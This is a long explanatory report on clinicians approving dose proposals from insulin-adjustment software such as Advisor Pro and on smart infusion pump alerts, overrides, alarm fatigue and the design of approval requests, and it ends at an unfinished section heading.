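The background rate, which clinicians call the basal rate, is the insulin that the pump delivers continuously, in units per hour. The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is how far one unit lowers blood glucose. All three can vary with the time of day. Before a meal, the patient enters the carbohydrate and the pump calculates:

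dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active

Suppose a teenager is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. Her glucose is 200 mg/dL, her target is 120 mg/dL, and no insulin remains active from earlier doses. With a carbohydrate ratio of 10 g per unit and a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, her dose is 6 + 2 = 8 units. If her physician approves a proposal to change the ratio to 8 g per unit, the dose for the same meal rises to 7.5 + 2 = 9.5 units. Because a lower ratio means more insulin, the direction of the change is easy to misread on a screen.

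The extra 1.5 units lower her glucose by another 60 mg/dL. This is the right change if her glucose has been running about 60 mg/dL too high after lunch. If the old ratio was correct, she ends up near 60 mg/dL, which is hypoglycemia, and this repeats at every similar lunch until someone changes the setting back.

### From upload to approval

Advisor Pro, from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, proposes changes to all three settings. The company now offers a platform called endo.digital, which appears to be Advisor Pro under a newer name. DreaMed Diabetes' *endo.digital Platform HCP User Manual* (2023) gives this procedure for pump users:

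1. The patient or clinic staff upload data from the pump and the glucose sensor or meter. Some sensors send their data automatically.
2. The clinician opens the patient's page and requests a proposal.
3. The software collects the last 21 days of data. It needs at least 12 usable days, which for a sensor means at least 67% of the expected readings, and at least three uses of the pump's dose calculator.
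4. The algorithm looks for patterns of high and low glucose, compares them with the doses the patient took, and proposes new settings, usually within a minute.
5. The clinician sees the current and proposed settings side by side, goes through the three kinds in turn, edits any of them, and approves the result.
6. The patient reads the approved settings in an app, in a PDF file or on paper.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* classifies the algorithm as fuzzy logic, which uses rules that treat conditions such as "high glucose" as a matter of degree.

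In each proposal, the algorithm can change a carbohydrate ratio by up to 30% plus 1 g per unit, and a background rate by up to 20% plus 0.05 units per hour. The teenager's ratio of 10 g per unit could therefore fall to 6 or rise to 14. A ratio of 6 would raise the insulin for the carbohydrate in her meal from 6 units to 10, an increase of 67%, while a ratio of 14 would lower it to 4.3 units, a cut of 29%. The limits thus leave more room to increase mealtime insulin than to reduce it, although too much insulin is the more immediate danger.

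The limits are also measured from the latest settings, so two maximum changes in a row would take the ratio from 10 to 6 and then to 3.2, roughly tripling the insulin for the same meal. The algorithm should propose this only if her glucose stayed high, and a clinician would have to approve both steps. But the second report would show 3.2 beside 6, so the clinician would need to check the first report to see the full change.

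### How the new settings reach the pump

Patients or their parents almost certainly enter the approved settings into the pump by hand. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Advisor Pro, the physician can approve, reject or change the proposals and then issues the updated plan to the patient. The manual also describes sharing the plan with the patient and does not mention sending it to the pump.

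The MobiHealthNews report *FDA grants DreaMed's de novo request for device-friendly diabetes software* describes clinicians sending a change to the patient's devices with one click. The FDA summary and the manual are more reliable, and "devices" may refer to the patient's phone. The manual allows the software to be used with any approved pump that does not adjust itself, and it is hard to see how one program could reprogram them all.

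The clinician's approval therefore does not change the pump's settings. If the patient ignores the message, the old ones stay in force, and the clinician may not find out until the next upload.

### What three weeks of readings can and cannot show

A clinician reviewing pump settings remotely can use three weeks of data to see whether a problem recurs, whereas a nurse in intensive care judges each intravenous insulin rate mainly from the latest readings. One high reading after a birthday party is no reason to change the settings, but if glucose is high after lunch on 15 of 21 days, the lunchtime insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio may well be wrong.

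The longer record also helps to distinguish a wrong setting from a late or missed dose. The distinction matters because a stronger ratio for someone who often forgets doses would cause hypoglycemia on the days when they remember. If the patient often takes insulin after starting to eat, the algorithm can suggest taking it earlier. The clinician also has time to phone the patient before deciding, while a nurse adjusting a drip every hour or two seldom has time for a comparable investigation.

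The main weakness of remote review is that the clinician is not with the patient. The algorithm takes no account of age, weight, illness, steroids, exercise or whether the patient can feel a low glucose coming on. DreaMed Diabetes leaves all of these to the clinician and advises against using proposals based on a period of illness, a major change in diet or travel across time zones. A bedside nurse can usually see that a patient is ill, but a remote clinician has to ask. If a patient had flu for six of the 21 days, the high readings could lead to a proposal for more insulin, which the patient would receive after recovering.

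Missing data can mislead as well. If only 12 of 21 days are usable, the algorithm may have no information about the other nine, and a teenager might leave the sensor off on the weekends when meals are least regular. Reviewing the past three weeks also cannot prevent hypoglycemia tonight, which the patient or a parent still has to notice and treat.

### The Nimri trial

Revital Nimri and colleagues in the NextDREAM Consortium compared Advisor Pro with physicians at seven specialist centers in the United States, Germany, Slovenia and Israel. The participants were 10 to 21 years old and had type 1 diabetes that was not well controlled. For six months, they received new pump settings every three weeks, based either on Advisor Pro's proposals or on a physician's own judgment.

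The trial's registry entry, Clalit Health Services' *Evaluation of the Dreamed Advisor Pro for Automated Insulin Pump Setting Adjustments*, lists 122 participants, and the review *Utility and precision evidence of technology* gives 122 as the number randomized. But the results in Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020) cover 108, 54 in each group. The other 14 may have left before treatment began, but if they left later, their absence could have biased the comparison.

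The table combines Healio's figures with those in the NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020). HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months.

| Outcome | Advisor Pro | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 50.2% | 51.6% |
| Readings below 54 mg/dL | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Fall in HbA1c | 0.32 points | 0.19 points |
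| Severe hypoglycemia | 0 events | 2 events |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 events | 1 event |

Advisor Pro was noninferior to the physicians in the trial, meaning its results were not worse than theirs by more than a preset margin. Three severe events are too few to show that it was safer. The fall in HbA1c was statistically significant only with Advisor Pro, as the consortium points out, but the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap heavily, so this is not good evidence that the software did better.

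The physicians worked at leading diabetes centers, but their adjustments may have achieved very little, in which case matching them would be a weak result. The 95% confidence interval for the change in HbA1c in their group ran from a 0.49-point fall to a 0.11-point rise. Both groups also spent only about half the time in range, well short of the usual goal of 70%. The trial had no group whose settings were left unchanged, so it cannot show how much either approach helped.

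Trials with insulin injections have had mixed results. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, 84 adults either received weekly dose proposals from an algorithm or used a calculator that did not adapt. After 12 weeks, HbA1c had fallen 0.40 points more with the algorithm. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* summarizes a three-month trial in which Bisio and colleagues randomized 80 people and found no significant difference in time in range.

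Neither Healio nor the NextDREAM Consortium reports how often physicians changed or rejected Advisor Pro's proposals, which makes the Nimri trial much harder to interpret. If physicians accepted nearly all of them, the software matched specialists more or less by itself, but if they rewrote a third, the result was due as much to the physicians as to the software. In the Advisor Pro group, 85% of physicians wanted to keep using the software, so they probably did not find correcting its proposals a burden.

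A charitable trust funded the trial through DreaMed Diabetes. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, a later review, objects that the trial's report did not fully disclose the algorithm or assess how well the results would carry over to ordinary care. Clalit Health Services' registry entry, *Use of Insulin Adjustment Device DreaMed Advisor Pro During Routine Clinical Use*, lists a completed study of 70 patients that could help address the second objection, but it gives no results.

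### Physicians disagree with one another

A physician reviewing a proposal has no agreed answer to check it against. Nimri, Dassau and colleagues (2018) gave 26 physicians from 16 centers the same three weeks of data from 15 patients and asked them to adjust the pump settings. The physicians fully agreed on the direction of the change only 41% of the time for background rates and about 45% of the time for carbohydrate ratios and correction factors. They completely disagreed about 10% of the time.

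Advisor Pro agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, and its changes were no larger than theirs. In *Adjustment of Insulin Pump Settings in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Nimri, Oron and Muller also found considerable differences among physicians. These studies suggest that Advisor Pro adjusts settings much as a typical specialist would, which is reassuring evidence against gross errors. No patient used the proposed settings, so the studies cannot show whose would have worked best.

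If physicians reviewed proposals by independently deciding which settings they would choose, they would probably change many of the proposals. A very high acceptance rate would suggest that they mostly check whether a proposal is reasonable, which is an easier test to pass.

### Daily approval of injected doses

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, report an acceptance rate, though their patients used injections, not pumps. They randomly assigned 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals to doses proposed by software called iNCDSS or doses chosen by senior endocrinologists. Each day for five days, the software read the patient's record and proposed doses for the next 24 hours, which physicians reviewed and confirmed on their morning rounds.

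Patients in the software group spent 76.4% of the time in range, compared with 73.6% in the endocrinologists' group. The adjusted difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). This met the trial's standard for noninferiority, which allowed the software to be up to 6 points worse, but it does not show that the software was better. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycemia.

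The physicians adopted 752 of 760 proposals (98.9%), so the trial was close to a test of the software's own doses. It is good evidence that those doses suited these patients, but much weaker evidence about the value of the morning review, which changed almost nothing. The adoption rate is also far above the 41% to 45% agreement among physicians who adjusted pumps independently. Those were different patients and a different task, but the gap is large enough to suggest that physicians approve many doses they would not have chosen themselves, which can be sensible when several doses would be safe.

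The patients were also relatively predictable. They ate standard meals, and the trial excluded people with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease. Ying and colleagues note that the trial did not cover patients on steroids or those whose glucose was high because of acute illness, the cases where a physician is most likely to have information the software lacks.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) found seven randomized trials of such systems, including this one. It describes the systems as safe so far but calls for larger and longer trials. The review does not appear to include the Nimri trial, which seems to meet its criteria.

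### Pumps that adjust themselves

Many newer home pumps use closed-loop control, guided by a glucose sensor. A pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes about 6,000 adjustments between reviews three weeks apart. The clinician reviews only the settings, which differ by model. Control-IQ, from Tandem Diabetes Care, starts from the background rate, carbohydrate ratio and correction factor that the clinician chose. The iLet, from Beta Bionics, starts from body weight and adapts, so the clinician has much less to set.

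Automatic adjustment makes some wrong settings less dangerous. If the background rate is too high overnight, the pump can reduce delivery as glucose falls. It can do less about a meal dose that is too large, because it cannot take back insulin it has already delivered. At the teenager's background rate of 0.8 units per hour, the pump would have to stop background delivery for nearly two hours to offset the extra 1.5 units.

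Self-adjusting pumps make the records harder to interpret. A patient's glucose may look steady all night because the pump kept delivering far more insulin than the programmed rate, so the clinician has to check insulin delivery as well as glucose. DreaMed Diabetes excludes these pumps from endo.digital because it has not tested the algorithm with them. The software cannot always detect when a pump was adjusting itself, so the company instructs clinicians to check and to reject the proposals if it was. Clinician approval can therefore catch proposals that the software should not have made, but only if the clinician remembers to check.

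It is uncertain how much clinicians can improve results by changing the settings of these pumps. *Clinical Management and Pump Parameter Adjustment of the Control-IQ Closed-Loop Control System* (O'Malley, Messer and colleagues, 2021) examined setting changes among 168 participants in a six-month trial because there was little evidence on the question.

### Sending proposals straight to patients

Researchers have also tried to remove the clinician from routine settings changes. *The Advisor Pro Direct Study*, from Clalit Health Services, was to have a non-physician staff member check each patient's glucose data against preset safety criteria. Advisor Pro's proposal would go to a physician if the data met any of those criteria, and otherwise directly to the patient. The comparison group was to receive usual care, in which a physician changed the settings if the patient asked for advice or a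 safety problem arose. The trial could therefore have compared unreviewed proposals with usual care, but not with physician-approved proposals. The registry lists the trial as terminated, with no reason or results.

DreaMed Diabetes is now testing a similar idea with injections. Its announcement, *DreaMed's MODI Dose Guidance Solution (DGS) Demonstrates Glycemic Safety and Improved Control* (2026), describes software that proposes doses directly to adult patients between clinic visits. In a study at one Slovenian hospital, HbA1c fell by an average of 0.38 points with no serious device-related adverse events. The announcement mentions no control group, and MODI is not yet on sale. The company's larger safety trial, *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes*, is enrolling patients for 13 weeks of treatment, but it has only one group, so it cannot compare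 MODI with clinician-approved doses.

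## Dose-limit warnings and pump alarms

Hospital pumps already interrupt nurses with dose alerts and delivery alarms, and software that needs a nurse's approval for each dose change adds more interruptions. Hospitals have logged millions of alerts and alarms, and these records are a useful guide to how nurses might respond to frequent approval requests.

### How a drug library checks a dose

A hospital's limits for a drug can differ between units. Litman, O’Neill and Beard (2020) explain in *What can we learn from smart-pump infusion data analysis?* that anesthesiologists, for example, may have different limits from other clinicians.

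Suppose an intensive care unit has a soft maximum of 50 mcg/kg/min and a hard maximum of 80 mcg/kg/min for propofol. The order for the 80 kg patient from the earlier example starts at 10 mcg/kg/min and allows up to 60.

| Dose the nurse enters (mcg/kg/min) | Pump rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.2 ml/h | Passes without an alert |
| 55 | 26.4 ml/h | Soft-limit alert, which the nurse may override |
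| 100 | 48 ml/h | Hard-limit alert, and the pump will not deliver this dose |

The entry of 100 is a tenfold error caused by a misplaced decimal point. The entry of 55 triggers an alert even though the physician's order allows that dose.

Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, distinguish three responses to an alert:

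- Cancel: the nurse abandons the entry and starts again. On the pumps they studied, a hard limit forces this.
- Reprogram: the nurse changes the dose or rate.
- Override: the nurse proceeds with the dose as entered.

Canceling does not always mean correcting. A nurse who cancels can start the same infusion in basic mode and avoid the limits altogether.

Some pumps also limit the size of a single change. With a limit of 30%, the first two steps of the sample order would trigger alerts, because going from 10 to 15 mcg/kg/min is a 50% increase and from 15 to 20 is 33%. The later steps are 25% or less. If a nurse accepted a proposal from dosing software to go from 4.8 to 7.2 ml/h, a pump with this limit could raise an alert about the 50% increase, and she would have to confirm the same change twice.

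Dose limits cannot catch an error that stays within them. If a nurse enters 30 mcg/kg/min instead of 15, and 30 is within the limits, the patient gets double the intended dose and no alert appears. The study protocol *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes a hospital-wide audit in which Husch and colleagues found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug. They estimated that smart pumps without a link to other systems would have prevented only one of these errors.

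### How often users override alerts

Users override most of the alerts they can. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) analyzed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. All the researchers work for the pump manufacturer Baxter. Melton and colleagues studied about 370,000 starts of continuous infusions from 2014 to 2016 in a 59-bed neonatal intensive care unit in Cincinnati.

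| Study | Kind of alert | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souza and colleagues | Soft limit | 1,256,976 | 1,176,327 (93.6%) |
| Souza and colleagues | Size of a single change | 2,574,738 | 2,519,136 (97.8%) |
| Melton and colleagues | Soft maximum | 10,168 | 8,075 (79.4%) |
| Melton and colleagues | Soft minimum | 5,358 | 3,500 (65.3%) |

Souza and colleagues also count 425,898 "good catches", alerts after which the user did not proceed with the original entry. This count overstates how persuasive the alerts were, because 68% of the good catches came from hard limits, which users cannot override. Of the 3.8 million alerts that users could override, only about 136,000 (3.6%) led to a change.

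Greater use of the library did not make users more likely to heed its alerts. Institutions that ran at least 95% of infusions through the library, the target ISMP recommends, had an average override rate of 96.3%, compared with 96.9% at the others.

The neonatal nurses overrode alerts less often. They may have been more cautious with newborns, or their limits may have suited their patients better, and the pump records don't show which. A few infusions accounted for many of the alerts. Among infusions with any alert, 17% had between 4 and 34. In one month, a single patient accounted for 75% of the unit's alerts, including all 415 for the opioid hydromorphone. Most of these clusters came from babies near the end of life, who needed far more pain relief and sedation than usual. A nurse caring for one of them repeatedly sees the same warning about a dose that everyone involved has agreed on,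 and could easily dismiss a warning about a real error along with the rest.

Hard limits took effect much less often but were more valuable. They stopped 160 attempts to exceed the maximum, some by many times the permitted dose. Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of these and found that 15 were true discrepancies. In the other five, the nurse had probably set a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing before connecting it to the baby. If those 20 were typical, the limits stopped about 120 real errors in three years, or roughly one every nine days.

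### Whether the overrides were appropriate

Pump records show what the nurse pressed but not why. To judge an override, someone has to read the patient's chart.

*Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) covers alerts at an earlier stage, when a physician or other prescriber orders a drug. In six adult intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, prescribers overrode 1,418 of 1,525 high-dose alerts (93.0%). A pharmacist and a research assistant compared each override with criteria that a group of clinicians had agreed on and judged 1,259 of the 1,418 (88.8%) appropriate.

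For continuous infusions, 426 of 429 overrides were appropriate, including all 262 for insulin. Many of these doses followed the hospital's own guidelines but triggered warnings because the limits came from a commercial database that the hospital had not adapted to intensive care. Inappropriate overrides were common with only a few drugs, such as the antibiotic ceftazidime (25 of 45 overrides).

Wong and colleagues report a fourfold increase in the risk of harmful drug reactions after inappropriate overrides, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They give rates of 5.0 reactions per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. The figure of 5.0 comes from one patient. Only 20 of the 159 inappropriate overrides led to the patient receiving the drug, and one of those 20 patients had a reaction, compared with 10 reactions after 791 appropriate overrides. Wong and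 colleagues report a P value below 0.001, but Fisher's exact test, the method they name, gives about 0.24 for these numbers.

These results also do not apply directly to nurses using pumps. A pharmacist and a nurse can still catch a prescriber's mistake, but a nurse who overrides a pump alert is usually the last person to check the dose. The study does show that most overrides can be good decisions even when the override rate is 93%.

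### What happened when hospitals revised their limits

A high override rate often means that the limits do not match the doses clinicians use. In the propofol example, the soft maximum is 50 mcg/kg/min and the order allows 60, so a nurse who follows the order to its maximum gets two unnecessary alerts, at 55 and 60. Raising the soft maximum to 60 would remove both. An accidental entry of 58 would then no longer trigger an alert, but an error that small matters much less than a tenfold one. In the Cincinnati unit, many morphine alerts concerned doses only 20% above the soft limit, which suggests that the limit was too low.

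Hospitals that have revised their limits generally report fewer alerts. *How to manage smart infusion pump drug libraries*, by Walroth, Smallwood and colleagues, describes a group of health systems that agreed on a common process for reviewing alerts. Over four years, alerts fell from 7.2 to 3.6 per pump per month. The researchers conclude that the process removed clinically insignificant alerts, but a count of alerts cannot show whether some useful ones disappeared too. According to *Optimizing smart pump technology by increasing critical safety alerts* (2015), Carolinas HealthCare System used scatter charts to find the drugs whose alerts were least meaningful, then revised the limits for those drugs.

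Better limits can also lead nurses to use the drug library more often. *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (Hughes, Cole and Tims, 2024) describes a pediatric hospital where staff used the library for only 46% of infusions. Of the measures tried there, updating the library had the largest effect, both in increasing its use and in reducing alerts.

A hospital can also tighten a limit. Murthy, Daley and colleagues (2017), in *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors*, studied five hospitals that added hard maximums for vasopressors:

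| | Before (19,377 entries) | After (46,303 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that triggered an alert | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Alerts classed as effective | 23.0% | 37.3% |
| Average excess over the soft limit | 188% | 95% |

Part of the rise in effective alerts follows from the definition, since nobody can override a hard limit. The smaller excess is more convincing evidence, because it means that doses above the soft limit exceeded it by much less. But a hard maximum on norepinephrine can also be dangerous, because if a patient in severe shock needs more than the library allows, the nurse may switch to basic mode and lose every other limit as well.

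The override percentage is a poor measure of whether revising a dose limit worked. Suppose a drug produces 100 alerts a month and nurses override 90. The hospital raises the limit, and the next month nurses override 19 of 20 alerts. The override rate has risen from 90% to 95%, but nurses have 71 fewer pointless alerts to dismiss. In an undergraduate thesis, *Are We Making Smart Pumps Smarter?*, Schaefer (2018) found this pattern at Indiana University Health. After the hospital group changed its limits, the override percentage rose for three of eight drugs even though alerts and overrides both fell. For three others, the percentage fell while the number of overrides rose.

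Hospitals can find bad dose limits before any patient is involved. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a test for a neonatal unit in which researchers programmed pumps for two imaginary babies weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. They entered 226 test cases, including rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high and mix-ups between drugs, to see which would trigger an alert. The same test would show how far wrong a proposal from dosing software could be before the pump's limits stopped it.

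### Priorities and sounds of alarms

Manufacturers design pump alarms around IEC 60601-1-8, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard sorts alarms into high, medium and low priority and requires consistent signals for each (IEC, 2020). The manufacturer assigns each alarm's priority through a risk analysis, based on how serious the harm would be if nobody responded and how soon it would occur.

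The older alarm sounds were short melodies that staff had to memorize. Under the 2020 amendment, each alarm combines a recognizable sound for the source of the problem, such as a heartbeat for the circulation, with a series of notes for its urgency. *Re-Sounding Alarms*, a review of alarm design, gives the number of notes. The lights and tones in the table are from pumps studied before the amendment in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* (Waterson and Bedner, 2019).

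| Priority | Light on the older pumps | Tone on the older pumps | Notes under the 2020 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Red | Rapid, high pitch | 10 |
| Medium | Amber | Rapid, low pitch | 3 |
| Low | Amber | Slow, low pitch | 1 |

Clinicians in simulated emergencies responded better to the recognizable sounds than to the melodies, according to *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*. Manufacturers may still use other sounds and claim compliance if they can show that theirs work better.

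The pumps in the Waterson study gave the same alarm for a blocked line whatever the drug, and new sounds do not solve this more basic problem. A nurse can usually leave a blocked antibiotic infusion for ten minutes, but not a blocked norepinephrine infusion. The drug library already records which drug is running, so a manufacturer could presumably use it to set the alarm's priority.

### How often pumps alarm and how long nurses take

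Yu, Obuseh and DeLaurentis (2021), in *Quantifying the Impact of Infusion Alerts and Alarms on Nursing Workflows*, examined up to a year of pump records from three community hospitals and one specialty hospital. Of 745,641 infusions, 213,870 (28.7%) had at least one alarm, while only 2.1% had a dose alert.

There were 430,585 alarms, an average of 0.58 per infusion across all infusions. The article's average of two alarms per infusion, which Mamdani and colleagues repeat, applies only to infusions that had an alarm.

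Other studies found higher rates. *Evaluating IV smart pump infusions and alarms in health systems* (Armistead, Giuliano and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 62 million infusions at 107 US hospitals. Waterson and Bedner, who worked for the pump manufacturer Becton, Dickinson and Company, used records from 1,183 European pumps.

| Study | Setting | Alarms per infusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Four US hospitals | 0.58 |
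| Armistead and colleagues | 107 US hospitals | 1.06 |
| Waterson and Bedner | Whole hospitals in Europe | 1.39 |
| Waterson and Bedner | Critical care | 4.50 |
| Waterson and Bedner | Pediatric intensive care | 8.61 |

Differences in pump models and alarm definitions probably explain some of this range. The contrast within the Waterson study is more informative. Critical care, where approval requests for vasopressors or insulin would appear, had more than three times as many alarms per infusion as the hospitals overall.

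A few mechanical causes account for most alarms. Four types made up 81.8% of alarms in the 107 hospitals. *Exploring the impact of medication type and infusion duration* (Armistead, Giuliano and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, found that the causes vary by drug. Antibiotics had more than the usual share of alarms for an open pump door or an air bubble, while heparin and related drugs had more for a blockage between the pump and the patient. In the four-hospital study, the odds of an alarm were 2.68 times as high for infusions that ran across a shift change as for those that ran only by day. Yu and colleagues suggest that handovers or patient movement may be responsible. Duration may also be a reason, because infusions that run across a shift change tend to be long and the study's adjustment for duration may not have fully removed its effect.

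Nurses resolved about three-quarters of the alarms within roughly a minute, but about 8% took more than four minutes. Alarms for accumulated air and for blockages on the patient's side took longest. The true share of long interruptions may be higher, because the analysis excluded 77,016 alarms with no recorded resolution and the slowest tenth of most of the others. Yu and colleagues convert these times into 10 to 13 hours of nursing time a day at each community hospital. This overstates the work, because the times include periods when the nurse is busy elsewhere or walking to the room, so they are more useful as a measure of how long infusions were interrupted.

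Even four minutes is a long time to go without norepinephrine, because half of the drug leaves the blood every two to three minutes. If a blocked line takes two minutes to build up enough pressure to trigger the alarm, and the nurse clears it four minutes later, a drug with a two-minute half-life will have fallen to about an eighth of its original level in the blood. When the line clears, the fluid trapped under pressure can enter all at once and push blood pressure too high. Waterson and Bedner found that average response times for four such short-acting drugs were generally within the drugs' half-lives, but many responses were slow.

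A networked system can send alarms to nurses who are away from the bedside, but someone still has to go there. In *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system*, nurses took an average of 1.8 minutes to respond to air in the line and 2.1 minutes to respond to a blockage or a wrong flow rate.

### Alarm fatigue

Clinicians who hear too many unimportant alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Mamdani and colleagues cite an intensive care study in which each patient's equipment produced an average of 45.5 alarms an hour. Pumps accounted for 9.6% of these, or about 4.4 an hour. Only 7.6% of pump alarms indicated a real problem, compared with 36.2% for all devices. The panel unanimously chose limiting alarms to clinically meaningful ones as its top priority.

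A nurse with two such patients would hear about 105 pump alarms in a 12-hour shift, and about eight would be real. A habit of ignoring alarms that are wrong 92% of the time is understandable, but it is dangerous when the pump is delivering norepinephrine.

In *Evaluation of interruptions during IV smart pump medication administration*, researchers observed 100 tasks in which intensive care nurses gave drugs by pump, and alerts and alarms took up 24.5% of the time. It is much harder to show that the number of alarms causes nurses to miss important ones than to document this burden. *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy*, a study of alarm sounds, notes that alarm fatigue has no standard definition. It also cites a 2017 survey in which about 40% of incidents and near misses involving alarm problems occurred even though the alarm had sounded. Fatigue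 could explain those cases, but so could noise, distance or a nurse being busy with a sicker patient.

The override rate for dose alerts in Melton and colleagues' unit rose from 71.4% in 2014 to 76.4% in 2016. They suggest that nurses may have become desensitized, but a change in the mix of alerts is a simpler explanation. In their data, soft-maximum alerts, which nurses overrode more often than soft-minimum alerts, grew from 40% to 77% of all alerts. If nurses had overridden each type at its three-year average rate throughout, this shift alone would have raised the overall rate from about 70% to about 76%.

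Hospitals can prevent many alarms, so that nobody has to decide whether they are safe to ignore. *Beep, Beep, Repeat*, guidance from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, attributes air alarms to causes such as filling the tubing too fast, leaving the drip chamber less than half full, and infusing cold fluids, which release bubbles as they warm. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which better preparation, warming the fluid, and adding a valve to the tubing reduced these alarms for some drugs. They also cite a neonatal unit that reduced alarm fatigue and reacted faster after it began monitoring infusions centrally and changed the nurses' surroundings.

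### Approval requests during a nurse's shift

The number of approval requests depends on how many patients the nurse has and how often the software makes a proposal:

requests per shift = patients × length of shift ÷ proposal interval

The table assumes a nurse with two intensive care patients, one drug per patient under the software's control, a 12-hour shift and 30 seconds for each request.

| Proposal interval | Requests per shift | Time spent answering |
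|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12 | 6 minutes |
| 1 hour | 24 | 12 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 48 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

The average interval between samples was two hours with Space GlucoseControl, and hourly proposals are typical for burn fluids. Twelve requests would add about 11% to the nurse's 105 pump alarms, which seems manageable. With 288 requests, the total would nearly quadruple to 393, or one interruption every two minutes. The 30 seconds also exclude the walk to the bedside and the time needed to resume an interrupted task.

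Averages understate the problem because requests would cluster, much as the neonatal alerts did. An unstable patient's dose changes more often, so the requests would come fastest when the nurse was already busiest.

One way to reduce the number of approval requests is to send them only for changes above a threshold, such as 10%. The software would have to compare each proposal with the rate the pump is delivering. Suppose the pump is running at 10 ml/h and the software proposes 10.5, 11 and then 11.5 ml/h. Each proposal is no more than 5% above the previous one, so comparing proposals with each other would never trigger a request, and the patient would stay at 10 ml/h. Compared with the actual rate, 11.5 ml/h is a 15% increase, so the nurse would get one request, instead of three without a threshold.

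Staff in the Blaha study accepted 99.6% of proposed insulin rates, and users in the Baxter data overrode 96.4% of the alerts that allowed an override. In both cases, they nearly always pressed the button that let the infusion go ahead. They were probably right most of the time, but neither percentage shows whether they read the screen first.

### When nobody answers a request

A nurse may be helping another patient when a request appears, so the software needs a rule for what happens in the meantime. The pump could keep its current rate, reduce the rate, send the request to someone else, or make the proposed change after a set time. The consequences depend on the drug and on whether the proposal is to raise or lower the dose:

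| Rule | Proposal to raise norepinephrine | Proposal to lower insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the rate | Blood pressure may stay too low | Patient keeps getting too much insulin |
| Reduce the rate | Blood pressure falls further, possibly within minutes | Usually safe for a short time, though glucose may rise |
| Escalate to another person | Treatment waits for a second person | Excess insulin continues until someone responds |
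| Proceed after a delay | Treatment arrives, but a false reading could cause an overdose | Excess insulin stops, but a falsely low reading could let glucose climb |

Holding the rate is the default in the insulin, fluid and home-pump systems described earlier. The trials tested this default only as part of the whole system, so they cannot show how it compares with the other rules.

The trial of Sedasys, which could lower propofol by itself but not raise it, gives some support for reducing the rate without approval. The same rule would suit insulin and opioids, but not norepinephrine. A preset reduction also resembles the fallback mode for a failed sensor, but here the sensor still works and only the nurse's approval is missing, so the software can act on a current measurement.

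If the pump makes a proposed dose change when no one responds within a certain time, it is under closed-loop control, and clinicians have only a chance to object. The closed-loop norepinephrine trials are indirect evidence for this design, but their patients had an investigator or anesthesiologist nearby. The pump would make unapproved changes only when no one had responded, which is when a bad reading would be least likely to be noticed.

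Escalating an approval request to another clinician keeps a person in charge, and the IEC alarm standard already describes much of how to do this. It distinguishes systems that guarantee delivery of an alarm from those that only provide information, and it defines how a clinician accepts or rejects responsibility for an alarm. A hospital could handle approval requests the same way. If the bedside nurse declined responsibility or did not answer within four minutes, the request would go to a colleague, and after another four minutes to a physician.

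The four-hospital alarm data give a rough idea of the workload. If nurses answered requests as quickly as they resolved alarms, about 8% of requests would wait more than four minutes. With hourly proposals for two patients, about two requests per shift would escalate to a colleague. With proposals every five minutes, about 23 would, and the colleague would soon face too many alerts as well. The colleague may also know little about the patient, which weakens the main reason for asking a person.

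A sensible rule would therefore differ by drug. For insulin, if no one answers within a few minutes, the pump could make a proposed reduction but hold the current rate for a proposed increase. For norepinephrine, it could allow small changes in either direction within limits the physician has set, and escalate anything larger at once. Under any rule, a proposal should expire. If the nurse returns after 40 minutes, the patient's condition may have changed, so the software should recalculate from a new measurement before she can accept a dose change.

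## Whether clinicians catch wrong dose proposals

Approval protects a patient from a wrong dose only if the clinician notices the error. Researchers have tested this by mixing wrong advice with good advice and counting how often people follow the wrong advice. In these experiments, physicians stopped most grossly wrong doses, but clinicians often followed advice with less obvious errors. The dosing experiments tested physicians and medical students, not the nurses who approve most insulin rates.

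### Complacency and bias

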